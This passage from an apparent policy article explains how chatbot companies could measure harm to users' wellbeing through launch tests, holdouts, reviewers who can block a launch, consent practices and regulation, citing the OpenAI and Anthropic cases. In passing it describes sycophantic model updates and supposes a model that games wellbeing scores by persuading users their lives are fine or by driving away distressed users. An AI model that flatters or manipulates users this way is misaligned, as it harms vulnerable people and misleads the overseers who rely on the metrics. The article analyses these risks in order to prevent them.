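A test needs far fewer people if it focuses on those most at risk. Suppose that 10% of users, such as those who are very lonely or have had a recent crisis, account for 80% of serious harm. Their rate of serious harm would then rise from 0.8% to 1.2%, and about 10,000 people per group would be enough. Teenagers also deserve a separate test. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 brief from the US government's audit office, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

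Testing on vulnerable users gives an unproven version to the people it is most likely to hurt. In the example, the new version harms about 40 extra people whether the team tests 80,000 ordinary users or 10,000 vulnerable ones, so concentrating the test doesn't reduce the number harmed. But if the company launched without noticing the problem, 450,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would be harmed. The test is defensible if the version has already done well in simulated conversations, the participants have consented, and someone outside the product team watches the results and can end the test early.

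Even if the company tests fragile users, it still needs a random sample of everyone else. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy made ordinary people less willing to apologise, and a test limited to fragile users can't show how widespread such an effect is.

### Keeping some users on the old version

Wellbeing effects can take months to appear, so the company should keep a randomly chosen group of users, often called a holdout, on the old version for perhaps six months after the launch and survey them alongside users of the new version.

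A holdout can also detect harm that builds up over several launches. Suppose ten updates each make people 0.02 SD lonelier. Each effect is within a limit of 0.05 SD, and detecting it would take about 40,000 people per group. Together the updates make people 0.2 SD lonelier, which could be detected by comparing 400 people who received all ten with 400 who received none.

The drawbacks of a holdout are mostly practical. The company has to keep the old model running and apply urgent safety fixes to it too. If the old model is worse, people kept on it may leave for a competitor, so the survey must continue to include them after they leave. And if the new version is clearly better for people, it becomes hard to justify keeping some of them off it.

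### Reviewers who can stop a launch

Experienced testers can notice problems that nobody has written a question about, but they can also be wrong or dislike change. A reasonable rule is that any two reviewers who describe a concern in writing can pause a launch until someone has tested it. For the April 2025 update, the written concern "its praise is excessive" would have been enough to set up a comparison of a few hundred replies, which takes days.

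Senior managers will sometimes want to overrule a reviewer or a guardrail. The company should require them to give their reasons in writing, and check six months later whether they were right.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. This is close to the rule above for reviewers and addresses what had gone wrong. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, though probably few people who enjoy trying new software are in trouble.

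OpenAI's later promises were vaguer. In August 2025 it wrote that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, and that its one test for itself was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Two employees could easily disagree about the answer. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases, alongside suicide and self-harm.

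| Step | OpenAI's posts of May, August and October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcomes chosen in advance | Standard tests of the model's replies, but no measure of users' lives |
| Guardrail limits | No figures |
| Vulnerable users | Difficult test conversations, but no trial with vulnerable people |
| Long-term comparison group | Not mentioned |
| Reviewers' concerns | Can block a launch |

OpenAI may do more internally than it has published. Its later system cards include A/B results on emotional reliance, but those results are also about the model's replies.

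Anthropic, by contrast, asked Claude users about their lives, as a launch test should, but didn't randomly assign them to different versions of Claude. A company that randomly assigned people to an old or a new version and asked them the same questions would have most of what it needs for a launch decision.

### When the wellbeing score becomes the target

Wellbeing scores are proxies too, and they become less trustworthy once people's bonuses depend on them, even if nobody cheats. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

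A product's average wellbeing score can rise because the users with the lowest scores have left. Suppose an app has 1,000 users with an average score of 60, including 50 distressed users who score 20 each. An update makes the assistant curt with distressed users, and 40 of them leave. The average for the remaining users rises to 61.7, even though nobody feels better.

A count of distressing conversations can fall without users feeling any better. If the assistant answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number, people will learn not to mention it. A team can also improve its survey results by asking just after a pleasant chat, or by having the assistant remind users how much progress they've made. The worst option is probably to train the model directly on predicted wellbeing scores, because the model might learn to persuade people that their lives are going well.

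Picking the version with the highest score can overstate its benefit. If a team tests 20 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 0.05 SD, the best one will score about 0.09 SD above average by chance. Testing the winner again on new users removes this bias.

Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. With the curt assistant, the survey average improves, but a count of people leaving would show the problem. With the assistant that silences people with hotline numbers, distress labels would fall while loneliness scores stayed the same. But if every measure counts towards bonuses, the team will eventually learn to satisfy all of them. The company should keep at least one measure out of training and pay decisions, and have people outside the product team choose and collect it. They can change the questions from time to time to make them harder to predict.

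### Growth targets

A company is most likely to relax its guardrails when it is worried about competitors. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to the memo that set the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

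In the same month, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The published safety commitments lacked the number and deadline that the growth target had. The two aims are compatible in principle, since a company can gain users by making a better product. But when a version falls just short on emotional reliance and would bring in 2% more daily users, people judged on the 5% target will find reasons to launch it. The person responsible for growth should not decide whether a version has passed its guardrails.

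Legal costs push the other way. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million privacy fine and a 67-page complaint to regulators, all within 14 months. These costs arise from rare, severe cases, so they give companies little reason to care about a slight increase in loneliness across all users.

### Adults who want a warmer chatbot

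After users complained that the safer model was cold, OpenAI let people choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". There is a strong case for offering this choice. Adults choose their own friends, drinks and television, and a company that overrides their choices for their own good should have better evidence of harm than an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

The case for letting users choose a chatbot's personality is weaker if people choose on impulse, can't foresee the effects or harm others. It is also much stronger for warmth than for manipulation. Someone who picks a friendly voice hasn't asked for a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for saying goodnight. A company can therefore offer the choice and still apply the same limits on clinging and flattery to every personality.

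To measure the effect of such an option without self-selection, the team can offer it to a random half of users and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other. If 20% of those offered the option accept, and it makes them 0.1 SD lonelier, the half offered it becomes 0.02 SD lonelier on average. Detecting that difference takes about 40,000 people per group, which is worthwhile because the comparison is unbiased and people remain free to choose.

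### Consent and crises

Few people expect an A/B test of a chatbot to include questions about loneliness or suicide. A company should ask separately for permission to survey people about their health, to link their answers to their usage and to analyse their conversations, so that they can agree to one without the others. It should ask even though refusals may skew the results.

The company also has to decide what it will do if an answer reveals that someone is in danger. An anonymous survey gets more honest answers, but nobody can contact a respondent who reports planning suicide. If the survey isn't anonymous, the company will know who is at risk and can hardly ignore the answer.

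OpenAI had to settle a similar question for chats. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. If someone seems to be planning to hurt others, human reviewers look at the conversation and may inform the police. At the time, OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. In February 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support.

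A survey team could likewise explain beforehand who sees the answers and what would lead someone to get in touch, show local crisis lines after any worrying answer, and offer a call from a trained person. If it doesn't have the staff for this, it should leave out questions about suicide and ask about general wellbeing instead. People should choose the contact themselves, because someone like Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, might answer less frankly if he thought someone would ring his brother.

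### What companies have to disclose

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing a chatbot. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders also asked how the companies make money from engagement and, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), how they handle complaints. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* (2025) reports that each company had 45 days to respond.

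These are the right questions, but the companies have to answer them to the FTC, not the public. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they don't require anyone to start measuring wellbeing. A year later the agency went further. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported an investigation on 30 September 2026 that also covers Anthropic, which had not received an earlier order.

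California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report to the state every year how often they referred users to crisis services. Mills notes that the law lets individuals sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed one. Suppose one company refers 9,000 of its 10,000 users in crisis, and another refers 10,000 of its 50,000. The second reports the higher number but does much worse. The count would be more useful if companies also had to estimate how many users needed a referral. It does at least concern a real weakness. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct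 people to help.

Mills also lists New York's companion chatbot statute and Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that restrict companion apps. More may follow, as state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026 (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). Ambrose favours transparency and targeted safeguards but warns that a patchwork of state rules would complicate compliance. It would also be bad for measurement, because figures based on different definitions can't be added up or compared.

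The FTC orders and SB 243 focus on children or crises. A broader wellbeing law could require large companies to publish, for each major release, the guardrails they had set, the results, and any decision to launch despite a failure. Outsiders could then judge the decision without seeing anyone's conversations.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can check a company's results only if they have access to the data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude usage (Anthropic, 2026). Each team analysed about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say over the findings. It believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's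 own usage data.

The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages without seeing any conversations. This protects users but makes mistakes hard to find. The teams tested their questions on a public set of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones.

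In Oxford's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These results only describe what happens during a conversation. To find out how people fare afterwards, researchers would need to survey consenting users over months and know which version each of them had. Anthropic found even the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand it.

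Companies can also support outside researchers by funding them. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $5 million in grants for outside research on how AI affects 13- to 17-year-olds. Reviewers were to score proposals partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings, including ones unfavourable to AI companies. Applications opened on 8 September, three weeks after OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens. The awards were due by mid-November, when the product was available everywhere OpenAI had planned. If OpenAI had held the new version back from a random group of teenagers for six months, the grant winners could have studied its effects with a proper comparison group.

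Researchers are also organising through the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced its launch in February 2026 under an earlier name, the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. The coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven research areas, including dependency, relationships and child development, and on plans for shared research infrastructure and a regularly updated review of the evidence.

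Shared infrastructure could be valuable if it leads researchers to use the same questions, so that results from ChatGPT, Claude and a small companion app can be compared. The coalition describes its review as a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy, and several of its backers campaign against technology companies. Those backers have an interest in finding harm, just as companies have an interest in not finding it. Each side's studies will be more convincing if it registers in advance which outcomes it will measure and lets the other side check the data.
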